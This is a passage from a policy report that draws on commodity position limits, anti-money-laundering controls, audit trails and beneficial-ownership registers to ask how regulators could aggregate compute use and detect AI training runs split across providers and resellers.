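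Another exemption covers independent account controllers, such as outside managers hired by an investment fund. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the managers must make all trading decisions without the fund's day-to-day direction, and the fund may keep only the control it needs to supervise them. A fund with three such managers therefore doesn't have to combine their positions.

These exemptions make control more important than ownership. They also rely heavily on what companies say about themselves, although the CFTC can demand proof. CME Group's *Position Limits* explains that exchanges can too.

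### What brokers report each day

The CFTC checks the limits with a system called large-trader reporting:

1. Every day, brokers report each account whose position is at or above a set size.
2. The broker also identifies who owns the account and who controls its trading.
3. The CFTC can send the trader a questionnaire about its owners and business, and about anyone else who controls its trading.
4. Staff combine the accounts that have a common owner or controller and compare the total with the limit.

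The reporting level is much lower than the limit. For natural gas, it was 200 contracts, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007). That is a tenth of today's spot-month limit, so a trader would have to hold just under the reporting level at eleven brokers to exceed the limit without appearing in the reports.

A government trying to find AI training runs of 10^26 FLOP could similarly require compute providers to report customers who use 10^25 FLOP or more. A developer would then need more than ten providers to avoid every report, and each provider would have to be unaware of the others or willing to stay quiet.

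### The Hunt family's soybeans

In the 1970s no one could legally hold futures on more than 3 million bushels of soybeans. Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, brothers from a Texas oil family, entered the market in 1976, and each soon held the maximum. The appeals court opinion *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nelson Bunker Hunt et al* (Seventh Circuit, 1979) describes what they did next.

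On 25 February 1977, Nelson Bunker Hunt bought 750,000 bushels of soybean futures in his son's name. A week later he bought another 750,000 for accounts he had opened for his three daughters. The children didn't have the money, so it came interest-free from their father's account. William Herbert's son Douglas also began buying, for himself and through a family company, partly with money from his father.

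By 14 April the Hunt family held more than 23 million bushels, nearly eight times the 3 million limit for one trader. The CFTC sued the two brothers, five of their children and a company they controlled. Eight unrelated traders could legally have held 24 million bushels between them, so the case depended on whether the Hunts were acting together.

In one six-week period, the brothers made eight trades on the same days, through the same broker, in almost identical quantities and at almost identical prices. An employee prepared statements that combined their holdings and profits, and later added the children's trades to the statements for Nelson Bunker Hunt. The court ruled that the positions should be counted together and that the CFTC didn't have to prove that the family meant to exceed the limit or move prices.

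One judge, dissenting in part, pointed out that the Hunts had reported all their trades on time. The CFTC had the data but still had to show that the accounts belonged together. It said the violation had begun by 17 January but didn't sue until 28 April, 101 days later. The Hunts kept the disputed positions until the contracts expired. If a regulator took as long to link several customers' computing, a 90-day training run would finish first.

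### How Amaranth moved its gas trades

Amaranth was an $8 billion hedge fund that bet heavily on natural gas in 2006. It traded on the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), which the CFTC regulated, and on the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), an electronic market that the law largely exempted from regulation. ICE's gas contracts were technically swaps, but traders used them like futures. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained records from both exchanges and reconstructed Amaranth's positions.

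NYMEX had a strict limit of 1,000 contracts for the last three days of trading. Before that, it used "accountability levels", under which a trader who held more than 12,000 contracts had to answer questions and might have to sell some. Amaranth exceeded its level almost every month. NYMEX reviewed the positions each time and usually let Amaranth continue, sometimes raising its level.

On 7 August 2006 Amaranth was short 53,979 September contracts and 47,995 October contracts on NYMEX. The next day NYMEX told it to reduce the September position. Amaranth cut that position by more than half within two days, at first by moving much of it into October. NYMEX objected to that too, and Amaranth complied. But it was building matching positions on ICE, where no limits applied. By 29 August, the last day of trading in the September contract, it was short 104,707 September contracts across the two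 exchanges, nearly twice the position NYMEX had told it to reduce.

Amaranth's traders knew the difference between the exchanges. In April the fund's lead energy trader, Brian Hunter, had praised ICE in a message for having "no expiration limits". When Hunter predicted that the CFTC would ask questions about a price spike at the end of August, another trader replied, "Until they monitor swaps no big deal."

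NYMEX could see only its own records, so it could underestimate or overestimate a trader's total position. On 24 July it saw that Amaranth was short 54,074 September contracts, but the fund was short another 16,879 on ICE. For October, NYMEX saw a long position of 24,136, but Amaranth had offset most of it on ICE, leaving a net position of only 2,255. A cloud provider has the same problem when it estimates a customer's total compute from its own bills.

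After Amaranth collapsed in September 2006, NYMEX began requiring traders to disclose their positions elsewhere if they wanted an exemption from its final-days limit. The Senate investigators found that only two applicants had disclosed any such positions, and warned that stricter disclosure at one exchange might drive traders to another. A cloud provider that asked customers about their other suppliers would also risk driving them to competitors.

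### What changed in the law

In 2008, Congress gave the CFTC the power to limit positions on electronic markets in any "significant price discovery contract", meaning one that helps set prices elsewhere (U.S. Code, *Excessive speculation*). The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended that power to swaps in general. The CFTC wrote new rules in 2011, but a court struck them down the following year.

The CFTC adopted broader limits in October 2020, by three votes to two, according to Mondaq's *CFTC finalizes rules on position limits*. These limits generally cover a trader's combined position across exchanges and private swaps. Companies had until January 2023 to comply with the limits on swaps, more than sixteen years after Amaranth's collapse.

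Cash-settled natural gas contracts, the kind Amaranth used on ICE, are still an exception. The limit of 2,000 applies separately on each exchange, with another 2,000 for equivalent private swaps. A trader who holds no contracts for physical delivery can hold 10,000 on each exchange and another 10,000 in swaps. With two exchanges, the total is 30,000 contracts, fifteen times the ordinary limit. Amaranth's September position would still have been far too large, but a smaller fund could gain by dividing its trades between markets.

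*EU lags UK on commodity position limits* (Tunstead, 2026) reports that the UK has handed position-limit powers to trading venues, and that the German energy company RWE wants the EU to follow. Exchanges know their own contracts well, but the Amaranth case makes it hard to see how an exchange could oversee position limits without information from its competitors.

### Do the limits work?

The evidence that huge positions can move prices is fairly good. For much of 2006, the gap between winter and summer gas prices was far wider than in earlier years, and it returned to normal once Amaranth collapsed. On 28 August, Amaranth accounted for over a quarter of exchange trading in September gas. That day, the gap between the September and October prices widened to about 35 cents, compared with a typical 7 or 8 cents.

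However, the Senate investigators couldn't say how much of the fall in September gas that month was due to Amaranth, because the price of physical gas was falling too. Some observers concluded from the collapse instead that the market had punished a reckless trader without regulators' help. The investigators answered that utilities and their customers had already paid inflated prices for winter gas.

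Whether limits prevent such price swings is less certain. The Hunts argued in court that the size of large traders' positions had no direct relationship to changes in soybean prices, citing studies from 1971 and 1973. The judges upheld the limit without settling the question. They ruled that the government had enough support for the limit when it set it, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether it was wise. *CFTC adopts new position limits for physical commodity derivatives*, a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, says the economic case for limits has long been open to question, especially for energy.

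There is better evidence that limits change what traders do. Amaranth cut its September position on NYMEX by tens of thousands of contracts within days of the exchange's order, and it valued ICE partly for its lack of limits. For compute, this evidence matters more than the doubts about prices, because a government that caps or counts compute isn't trying to steady its price. But the government should expect developers to move to any provider outside the rules.

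### Three companies and one capacity limit

Suppose a country limits each customer to 12 million TPP, the same limit as in the US remote-access rule. Unlike that rule, the limit covers customers of every nationality and adds up what each one rents from all providers. A parent company owns 12% of an affiliate. Under an agreement with an independent partner, the parent's engineers also decide what the partner's chips do. Each of the three companies rents H100s from a different provider.

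| Company | H100s | Aggregate TPP | FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 700 | 11.1 million | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Affiliate | 600 | 9.5 million | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| Partner | 500 | 7.9 million | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| All three | 1,800 | 28.5 million | 2.2 × 10^25 |

Each company is under the limit and could not reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within a year on its own, but the three together could reach it in less than six months.

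If the country copied the commodity rule, the parent would have to count all 1,800 chips, which is 2.4 times the limit. The affiliate's chips count because of the parent's 12% stake, and the partner's count because the parent directs its computing. If the affiliate could show that it ran its own research with its own staff, the parent would not have to count the affiliate's 600 chips. It would still have to count 1,200 chips, or 19 million TPP.

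A majority-ownership rule would miss all this. The US Treasury's rule on reporting large holdings of government bonds, reproduced by CustomsMobile, counts companies as affiliates if one owns more than 50% of the other. Under that test, the parent would count only its own 700 chips and stay within the limit.

The 12% stake is also the easiest part of the arrangement to change. If the parent sold a quarter of its shares, it would own 9% and the ownership test would no longer apply. Common direction is harder to give up, because companies training one model together have to start from the same parameters, exchange updates and follow one plan. A regulator could look for the same engineers logging in at all three providers, one company paying another's bills, or checkpoints moving between them. The CFTC used very similar evidence against the Hunts: matching trades, combined statements and family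 loans.

The exemption for independent companies would be essential because large cloud companies own big stakes in AI developers. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. A 10% ownership test with no exemptions would add all of OpenAI's computing to Microsoft's, and a regulator could not tell from the total who was training what.

None of the three providers could do this calculation. The parent's provider doesn't know who rents from the other two, and the partner's agreement may not appear in any public register. A regulator would need all three providers' reports and the companies' answers about who controls them.

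### The AI Diffusion Rule's yearly cap

The US government once wrote a rule that added up the chips a company bought from different sellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. One exemption let companies in most countries buy a small number without a licence, up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips could do about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

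The cap applied to the buyer's total from all exporters. A company that bought 1,000 H100s from one exporter in March could buy only about 700 from another in September. Before each sale, the buyer had to certify that the order wouldn't take it over the cap, and the exporter had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days of shipping. Exporters also had to notify BIS of shipments above 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), and buyers had to notify BIS when they reached the cap. BIS would therefore have had reports from both sides of each large sale, more than the CFTC had for Amaranth's trades on ICE.

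BIS limited the exemption to chips that an exporter shipped directly to the company that would own them, so anyone who bought through a distributor needed another exemption or a licence. BIS therefore didn't have to trace small orders through a chain of sellers. A rule for cloud computing could similarly give lighter treatment to customers who rent directly from a chip's owner, though that would put honest resellers at a disadvantage.

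The cap had a weakness that the CFTC's aggregation rule was designed to avoid. BIS defined the recipient as the entity that owned the chips, and didn't mention adding up purchases by sister companies when it explained the cap. If each company counted separately, ten subsidiaries of one group could have bought about 17,000 H100s a year between them. The same rule also limited where certain approved data centre companies could put their chips, and for that limit BIS did count the chips of all their parents and subsidiaries.

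The cap also applied to each calendar year separately, so a company could have bought 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 in January. And because it covered chips a company owned, it wouldn't have stopped the company from renting more.

Exporters were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how many buyers would have signed false certificates or how quickly BIS would have noticed.

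### Where compute differs from soybeans

Commodity futures are much easier to add up than compute because every September gas contract on NYMEX is the same. To add up compute, a regulator would first have to convert H100s and B200s into a common unit, and the number of operations would still depend on utilisation.

Futures also pass through a clearing house, which stands between the buyer and seller of every contract and collects money from whichever side is losing. Each position therefore appears in the books of a broker that the regulator already supervises. No company does this for rented chips. A reseller with a few thousand GPUs doesn't have to join any central system, and its contracts may be recorded only in its own files.

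A futures position also stays on the books until the trader closes it, so one reading at the end of each day shows most of what the CFTC needs. Computing is used up as it happens, so a customer could rent 10,000 chips at midnight, return them at six in the evening, and have none at the time of the daily reading. Compute providers would have to report hours used over a period, much as electricity companies read meters.

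Setting the limit is another difficulty. The CFTC can set one at a quarter of deliverable supply because a trader's ability to squeeze a market depends on their share of it. The danger from an AI model doesn't shrink as the world's supply of chips grows, so a compute threshold has to be based on a judgment about what models trained with a given amount of compute can do, which changes as algorithms improve.

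The CFTC limits positions to protect prices, and a trader who exceeds a limit can usually undo the position by selling. A court can also make the trader hand back the profits, as the Seventh Circuit ruled in the Hunts' case. Neither remedy works well after someone has trained and copied a model, so a compute regulator would have to link the accounts while the training was still running.

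## How do money-laundering controls deal with split payments and chains of intermediaries?

A developer that wants to hide a training run is more like a money launderer than like the Hunts or Amaranth. The Hunts reported their trades on time, and Amaranth answered when NYMEX asked about its positions, whereas money launderers try to stay out of the records altogether. They split large sums into small ones and move money through companies and banks that each know only their own customer.

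Textbooks usually divide laundering into three stages. In placement, the launderer puts criminal cash into the financial system, for example by depositing $500,000 of drug money in 56 lots of just under $9,000. In layering, the launderer moves it through several accounts, companies and countries until its origin is hard to trace. In integration, the money returns looking legitimate, perhaps as a loan from a foreign company that the launderer secretly owns.

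Renting chips through a reseller and a shell company resembles layering in money laundering. Placement has no real equivalent, because an AI developer usually starts with legal money from investors. Some of banks' warning signs, such as a small restaurant depositing more cash than it could earn, would therefore be of little use to a compute provider.

### The $10,000 cash report

When a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one day, a US bank must report it to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The Treasury set that level in 1972, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). In 1987 it began requiring banks to add smaller transactions together, because people were splitting larger ones. A customer who deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon therefore triggers a report. The report covers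 both the person at the counter and the person whose money it is.

eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to combine transactions only if it "has knowledge" that they are by or for the same person. If three strangers each deposit $9,000 for one drug dealer and the bank doesn't know they are connected, it doesn't have to file a report. Banks disagree about how much they have to check. GAO found that one large bank recorded who was at the counter for transactions of $500 or more, while three others didn't do so below $10,000.

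FinCEN requires more than common ownership before a bank adds several companies' cash together. In one case it considered, a man owned three companies, and the staff of all three were paid from a single account. FinCEN treats such shared spending as a sign that the companies are one business, whose cash the bank should add together. Under the CFTC's 10% ownership test, the three companies would normally have been counted together even without the shared account.

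A similar rule for compute would require a reseller to add up the GPU-hours across all accounts it knew were for the same customer, and to report totals above a set level. The reseller would need a record of each account's chip types and hours, who opened the account, and whose work it was used for.

A one-day window would be far too short for compute, though. Suppose the reporting level were 100,000 GPU-hours a day, or about 4,200 chips running all day. A developer could use 4,000 H100s every day for 90 days without triggering a report. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's threshold. A compute rule would have to add up usage over many months.

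### Splitting as a crime

No bank can add up deposits at other banks, so in 1986 Congress made it a crime, called structuring, to split cash transactions to avoid the reports required above $10,000. The offence covers transactions spread over several banks and several days, even if the customer never reaches $10,000 at any one bank on any one day.

The leading case on intent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official explained that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without reporting it. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to accompany him, and he went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each.

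The Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The law punished people who "willfully" broke it, so the majority held that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew that splitting the payment was illegal. They had proved only that he knew about the reports and wanted to avoid them. The majority pointed out that people can have fairly innocent reasons for splitting cash, such as a fear that the bank's reports will attract burglars.

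Congress responded within months, removing the willfulness requirement in September 1994, according to the Department of Justice. Prosecutors now have to prove that the customer knew about the reporting requirement and meant to evade it, but not that the customer knew evasion was a crime.

A compute version of the offence would prohibit customers from dividing their rentals among resellers to avoid a report, and resellers from helping them. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the resulting model was dangerous, just as they never alleged that Ratzlaf's cash came from crime. But they would have to prove that the customer meant to avoid a report, which would be harder than with cash. Few honest people take $9,000 to each of ten banks, but Anthropic openly buys computing from at least six suppliers because no single one has enough.

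Resellers would therefore have to keep quotes and correspondence as well as bills. If a customer asked for 4,000 chips, learned about the reporting threshold, cut the order to 900 and placed similar orders elsewhere, the emails would be much better evidence of intent than the invoices. Making it an offence to split orders to avoid reporting might deter a company with lawyers and investors to worry about, but it wouldn't reveal a split run that nobody had noticed.

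### Customer details that travel with a payment

A payment can pass through several banks between the payer and the payee. The travel rule requires each US institution to send the next one information about the payment, including the payer's name, address and account number and any details it has received about the payee. This stops a launderer from evading an investigator just by adding another bank to the chain.

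The rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more. In 2020 FinCEN proposed lowering that threshold to $250 for international transfers and, jointly with the Federal Reserve, proposed the same cut to a separate record-keeping rule. The agencies withdrew both plans on 9 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*. The plans had drawn nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters warned that the change would burden small institutions and push people who send money home towards less regulated services.

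The difference between keeping records and passing them on matters for compute too. BIS's 2024 proposal would usually have left customers' names in the foreign reseller's files. A travel rule would make the reseller send the customer's identity to its supplier. With three resellers in the chain, each would have to pass the name on until it reached the owner of the chips.

A bank knows the payee when it sends the money, but a reseller of computing may reserve 2,000 chips in January, find a customer in March and replace that customer in June. The reseller would have to send a new message whenever the user changed. Each message would need to include the user's identity, the contract under which the reseller obtained the chips, the type and number of chips, and the start and finish times. Since resellers don't want their suppliers to see their customer lists, the messages might have to go to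 a regulator rather than the supplier.

A travel rule also depends on every company in the chain passing on what it receives. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking US sanctions and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion. Its staff had left the names of sanctioned customers out of payment messages to American banks. A reseller could similarly give its own name instead of its customer's. If the customer is a shell company, even accurate messages may not reveal who owns it.

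### Banks whose customers are other banks

A correspondent account is one that a bank holds for another bank. For example, a small Honduran bank with no office in the United States can use an account at an American bank to make dollar payments for its customers. The American bank never meets those customers. A chip owner that supplies a reseller is in much the same position with respect to the reseller's customers.

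The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 requires American banks to assess each foreign bank they serve, including its business, its supervision at home and its record on money laundering. They must also find out whether certain high-risk foreign banks provide accounts to other foreign banks. American banks can't serve a bank that has no physical presence anywhere, and they must take reasonable steps to ensure that such a bank doesn't indirectly use an account they provide to another foreign bank.

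American officials can also demand records about the account from the foreign bank. If the foreign bank neither complies nor contests the demand, officials can order the American bank to close the account within ten business days. This gives the US government some power over a bank outside its jurisdiction, because few international banks can manage without access to dollars.

Some foreign banks let their customers directly use the bank's correspondent account at an American bank, for example by writing checks on it. If the foreign bank is high-risk, the American bank must find out who those customers are. The same principle would make sense for compute. If a reseller's customer logs straight into the owner's machines, the owner should have to identify that customer. If the reseller only sells access to software that it runs on the machines, checking the reseller may be enough.

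For compute, an equivalent duty would require the owner of the machines to check each reseller before supplying it, ask whether it sells to other resellers, test a sample of its customer files, and stop supplying it if it refused to cooperate. The owner would need a list of the resellers further down the chain, the results of those tests, and login records showing who used the machines. BIS's 2024 proposal relied on annual certificates and didn't require suppliers to test the files.

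The HSBC case shows why testing matters. In 2012 the bank admitted failures in its controls and agreed to pay $1.9 billion. Its American arm had treated HSBC's Mexican affiliate as low-risk and failed to monitor more than $670 billion of wire transfers from it. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the American arm, which could easily have examined the affiliate's files because both belonged to the same group. A cloud company will find it harder to examine an unrelated reseller in another country, and may be just as reluctant to question a profitable customer.

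### False orders on a stock exchange

Suppose a trader wants to buy 1,000 shares at $10.00, but no one will sell for less than $10.05. The trader places five orders, each to sell 5,000 shares at slightly higher prices, without intending to sell. Other traders see 25,000 shares for sale, expect the price to fall and lower their own asking prices. When one of them sells to the trader at $10.00, the trader cancels the false orders. The trader saves only $50, but software can repeat the trick hundreds of times a day.

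If the trader places the false orders on one exchange and buys the shares on another, neither exchange sees the whole scheme. The first sees cancelled orders, which are very common for honest reasons, and the second sees an ordinary purchase. Using a different broker for each half also keeps the brokers from noticing.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, ordered the exchanges in 2012 to build a database that could link orders and trades across brokers and exchanges. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains how it works. Brokers and exchanges report every order, change, cancellation and trade. Each report carries an identifier that links it to the step before, so investigators can follow an order from one firm to the next. Each customer also has a code that stays the same at every broker, so an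 investigator can see that the customer who cancelled 25,000 shares on one exchange bought 1,000 on another.

The Consolidated Audit Trail took twelve years to complete, even though its users already had to register with the SEC or an exchange. It also cost far more to run than the SEC expected. In 2016 the agency estimated $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. Much of the difference was due to volume. The plan's estimate was about 14.6 trillion records a year, but brokers and exchanges reported 154 trillion events in 2024. After cuts, the budget for 2026 was about $156 million.

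Privacy has been just as contentious. The American Securities Association, a trade group that has also fought the system's funding in court, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". In January 2026 the SEC removed the requirement to collect names, addresses and years of birth. Investigators can still use a customer's code to follow them from broker to broker, but must ask a broker for the name. That seems a sensible compromise, because most searches for suspicious patterns don't need names.

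On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail and cut its running costs by more than $100 million a year (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Congress, rather than the industry, would fund it. The 29 exchanges and associations that now govern it would lose that role, and the public can comment on the proposal until 25 January 2027 (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*).

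Compute regulators could link reports together as money-laundering controls do, but require less detail. They don't need a record of every time a scheduler moves a job from one chip to another. Monthly compute totals for each customer and each resale contract would let them answer most of their questions with a tiny fraction of the data.

### How much dirty money do the controls catch?

Available estimates suggest that authorities freeze or confiscate very little criminal money. Europol calculated in 2016 that European authorities froze about 2.2% of criminal proceeds and permanently confiscated 1.1%. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities worldwide seize or freeze less than 1% of laundered money, and probably about 0.2%. These percentages are rough because nobody knows the true amount of criminal money. But even if Europol's figure for confiscations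 were too low by a factor of ten, criminals would still be keeping almost nine-tenths of the money.

Officials don't look at most of the cash reports either. GAO found that banks and other businesses filed about 167 million of them in the ten years to September 2023, and that law enforcement agencies opened or downloaded only 5.4% through FinCEN's portal. Some agencies also use their own copies of the data. With those included, agencies accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023. These figures can overstate or understate how many reports investigators read, because a report counts as accessed if an investigator downloads it in a batch of 5,000 and never reads it, but not if the investigator reads its key details in the search results.

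Banks and their customers bear most of the cost. The $56.7 billion that Heim and Egan cited for financial firms' compliance in the United States and Canada covers much more than cash reports. In a 2020 study of eleven American banks, GAO found that the three smallest spent about 2% of their operating expenses on complying with these rules, while the three largest spent less than 1%. Compute checks would probably also cost small resellers more, relative to their size, than large ones.

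Banks also close accounts that look risky, whether or not the customer has done anything wrong. The same audit office estimated from a 2018 survey that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Worldwide, the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements, though low profits also contributed. If a cloud company faced large fines for a reseller's mistakes, the easiest response would be to stop supplying small resellers. That would shorten the chains that regulators have to follow, but it would also hurt start-ups that depend on those resellers for cheap capacity.

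Law enforcement agencies can make a serious case that the cash reports are worth collecting. In GAO's survey, an estimated 96% of agencies with direct access had used the reports in the previous three years, and 91% considered them important. A report can show who carried the cash into the bank, which ordinary bank records may not. Investigators can't know in advance which reports they will need, so a low rate of use is partly to be expected.

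The agencies also argue that the reports work by changing what criminals do. People who avoid the $10,000 report have to split their deposits, and this splitting, known as structuring, looks suspicious. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 cases of suspected structuring a year from 2019 to 2023. The share of money seized doesn't reflect this effect. It also doesn't reflect any crime that people gave up on because laundering the proceeds was too difficult, and nobody can measure how much crime that is.

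The deterrence argument is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the number of reports. An estimated 90% of the surveyed agencies said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% said these would have been about as efficient. An estimated 67% had at least occasionally used cash reports to spot the need for an investigation, but officials at many of the agencies GAO interviewed said they didn't typically start investigations that way. They more commonly searched the reports for leads on somebody already under investigation, which would be little help in finding an AI developer that nobody suspects yet.

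### Far fewer reports for compute

People have long complained that there are too many cash reports. GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) warned that the volume, then nearly 50 million since the system began, was making analysis difficult and expensive. Businesses now file about 18 million a year. The $10,000 reporting threshold has never risen with inflation. GAO calculated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023. Adjusting for inflation would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports each year since 2014. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department might raise its reporting thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

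Compute regulators can avoid this problem because large buyers are scarce. The 12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated were operating at the end of 2025 could supply about 105 billion GPU-hours a year. If customers had to be reported once they used 7 million H100-hours in a year, enough for 10^25 FLOP, there could be at most:

**105 billion ÷ 7 million = 15,000 customers worldwide**

This maximum assumes that the chips are never idle and that every customer uses exactly the reporting amount. A few companies use a large share of the chips, so the real number would be much lower. Resale would add some duplicates, because each company in a chain would report the same hours. But fifty officials could read 15,000 reports a year at one or two a day each. Lowering the reporting level to 10^24 FLOP, which would catch smaller pieces of a split run, would raise the maximum to 150,000, still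 less than 1% of the number of cash reports.

The SEC has a simpler system for large traders that would suit a market of this size. Anyone who trades at least $20 million of shares in a day or $200 million in a month must register with the SEC, which issues a number that the trader gives to every broker. Brokers must also watch for large traders who haven't registered. A developer could use one number with all its providers and resellers, so officials could add up its computing without a database of every job. A developer trying to avoid detection wouldn't register, but a request for thousands of chips from a customer without a number would be an obvious reason to ask questions.

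Reports based on suspicion could still become too numerous. Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that if banks face heavy fines for missing a suspicious payment, they protect themselves by reporting payments that aren't very suspicious, and the useful reports get lost among the rest. FinCEN (2026) has proposed letting banks concentrate on higher-risk activity. In the proposal, FinCEN concedes that no institution can detect every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. Compute providers would have the same incentive to over-report if governments punished every missed training run but not careless reports.

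A fixed reporting threshold will also go out of date faster for compute than it did for cash. The Treasury left its $10,000 cash threshold unchanged for half a century while inflation brought more ordinary deposits above it, and most of the reports it collected were unnecessary. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary businesses will likewise reach any fixed number of operations, while better algorithms will let developers train more of the models regulators want to track without reaching it. A regulator that left its compute threshold unchanged could therefore receive more reports each year and still miss those models.

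## Does beneficial-ownership reporting reveal who is really behind a company?

A report that Birchwood Holdings used 70 million GPU-hours is of little use if nobody knows who is behind the company. Beneficial-ownership rules are meant to solve this problem by requiring a company to tell a government register, or its bank, which people ultimately own or control it. Most of these rules combine tests of ownership, usually a stake of 25%, and control, such as the power to appoint most of the directors.

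### Three layers of companies

Suppose Alice owns 60% of Top Ltd, Top owns 60% of Middle Ltd, and Middle owns 60% of Renter Ltd, which rents AI chips. Bob, an investor who takes no part in the business, owns the other 40% of Renter. Multiplying along the chain gives Alice's share of Renter:

**60% × 60% × 60% = 21.6%**

That is below 25%, so a register that used only this calculation would list Bob but not Alice. A control test would identify Alice, because she can outvote everyone else at Top and so decide how Top votes at Middle and how Middle votes at Renter.

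Alice can also avoid a simple control test. If she sells a quarter of her Top shares to a cousin who always votes as she asks, she has 45% of Top and no majority in any company. Many laws count an informal arrangement like this as control, but it appears in the register only if somebody discloses it.

Britain follows majority stakes down the chain instead of multiplying the percentages, so before the sale Alice counts as holding all of Middle's 60% of Renter. From July 2027 the European Union will multiply the shares along each chain, add the results from different chains, and apply a separate control test. Both systems should identify Alice before she sells to her cousin, but after the sale they depend on what she and the companies disclose.

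Many companies have no 25% owner even though nobody is hiding anything. Five equal shareholders own 20% each, and an AI start-up that has raised money several times may have dozens of investors. With a 10% threshold, the level US commodity regulators use for traders, a company would need at least eleven equal shareholders to have no qualifying owner. Where no owner qualifies, EU companies name a senior manager instead, which may tell a regulator very little about which developer is behind the company.

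### America's register loses its American companies

The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, required companies to tell FinCEN who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. Reporting began in January 2024 and was supposed to cover about 32 million companies. The database was never public. Investigators could use it, and the law allowed banks to use it with a customer's consent, but a cloud company couldn't look up a customer.

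Judges in Texas blocked the requirement nationwide in two cases. Both orders had been lifted by 18 February 2025, but on 2 March the Treasury announced it wouldn't enforce the act against Americans or American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Later that month FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still had to report, but no longer had to name their American owners.

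This left about 20,000 companies still required to report, or one in 1,600 of the original total, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. A final rule in August 2026 made the exemption permanent. FinCEN also said it would delete the information it already held on American companies and owners.

The government's main argument was cost. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that initial reports would cost $21.7 billion in labour in the first year, or roughly $680 per company. It adds that most of these companies are honest small businesses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the change would not compromise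 national security.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026. They argue that FinCEN had no authority to exempt nearly every company Congress meant to cover, and they want the court to stop the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting. Oregon's attorney general, who leads the case, said the exemption gave "a green light to all sorts of criminals" (Nguyen, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats*).

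A federal appeals court ruled in December 2025 that Congress had the power to pass the Corporate Transparency Act, and in October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the challenges, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*. A future administration could therefore bring back domestic reporting without a new law, though it might have to collect much of the data again.

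The cost argument is reasonable when the rule covers millions of hairdressers and builders. It is much weaker for large compute customers, because there can be at most about 15,000 of them worldwide at the reporting level discussed in the previous section. At $680 each, 15,000 first reports would cost about $10 million.

Even the original act would not have covered some shell companies that matter for AI. It exempted companies with more than 20 full-time US employees, over $5 million in US revenue and an American office, as well as their wholly owned subsidiaries. A large AI developer could therefore have rented chips through a new, wholly owned Delaware subsidiary without reporting who owned it. A start-up with no revenue would usually have had to report.

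### What American banks still have to ask

A separate 2016 rule still requires banks to identify the owners of their business customers. It covers each person who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person who runs it. The bank checks these people's identities, but it can generally accept the customer's word that they are the owners unless it has reason to doubt it.

Banks once had to collect beneficial-ownership information again each time a company opened another account. FinCEN dropped that requirement in February 2026, and on 17 November it proposed writing the change into the rule. Under the proposal, banks would collect the information when a customer opens its first account, and again if they learn something that casts doubt on it or if their own risk checks require it.

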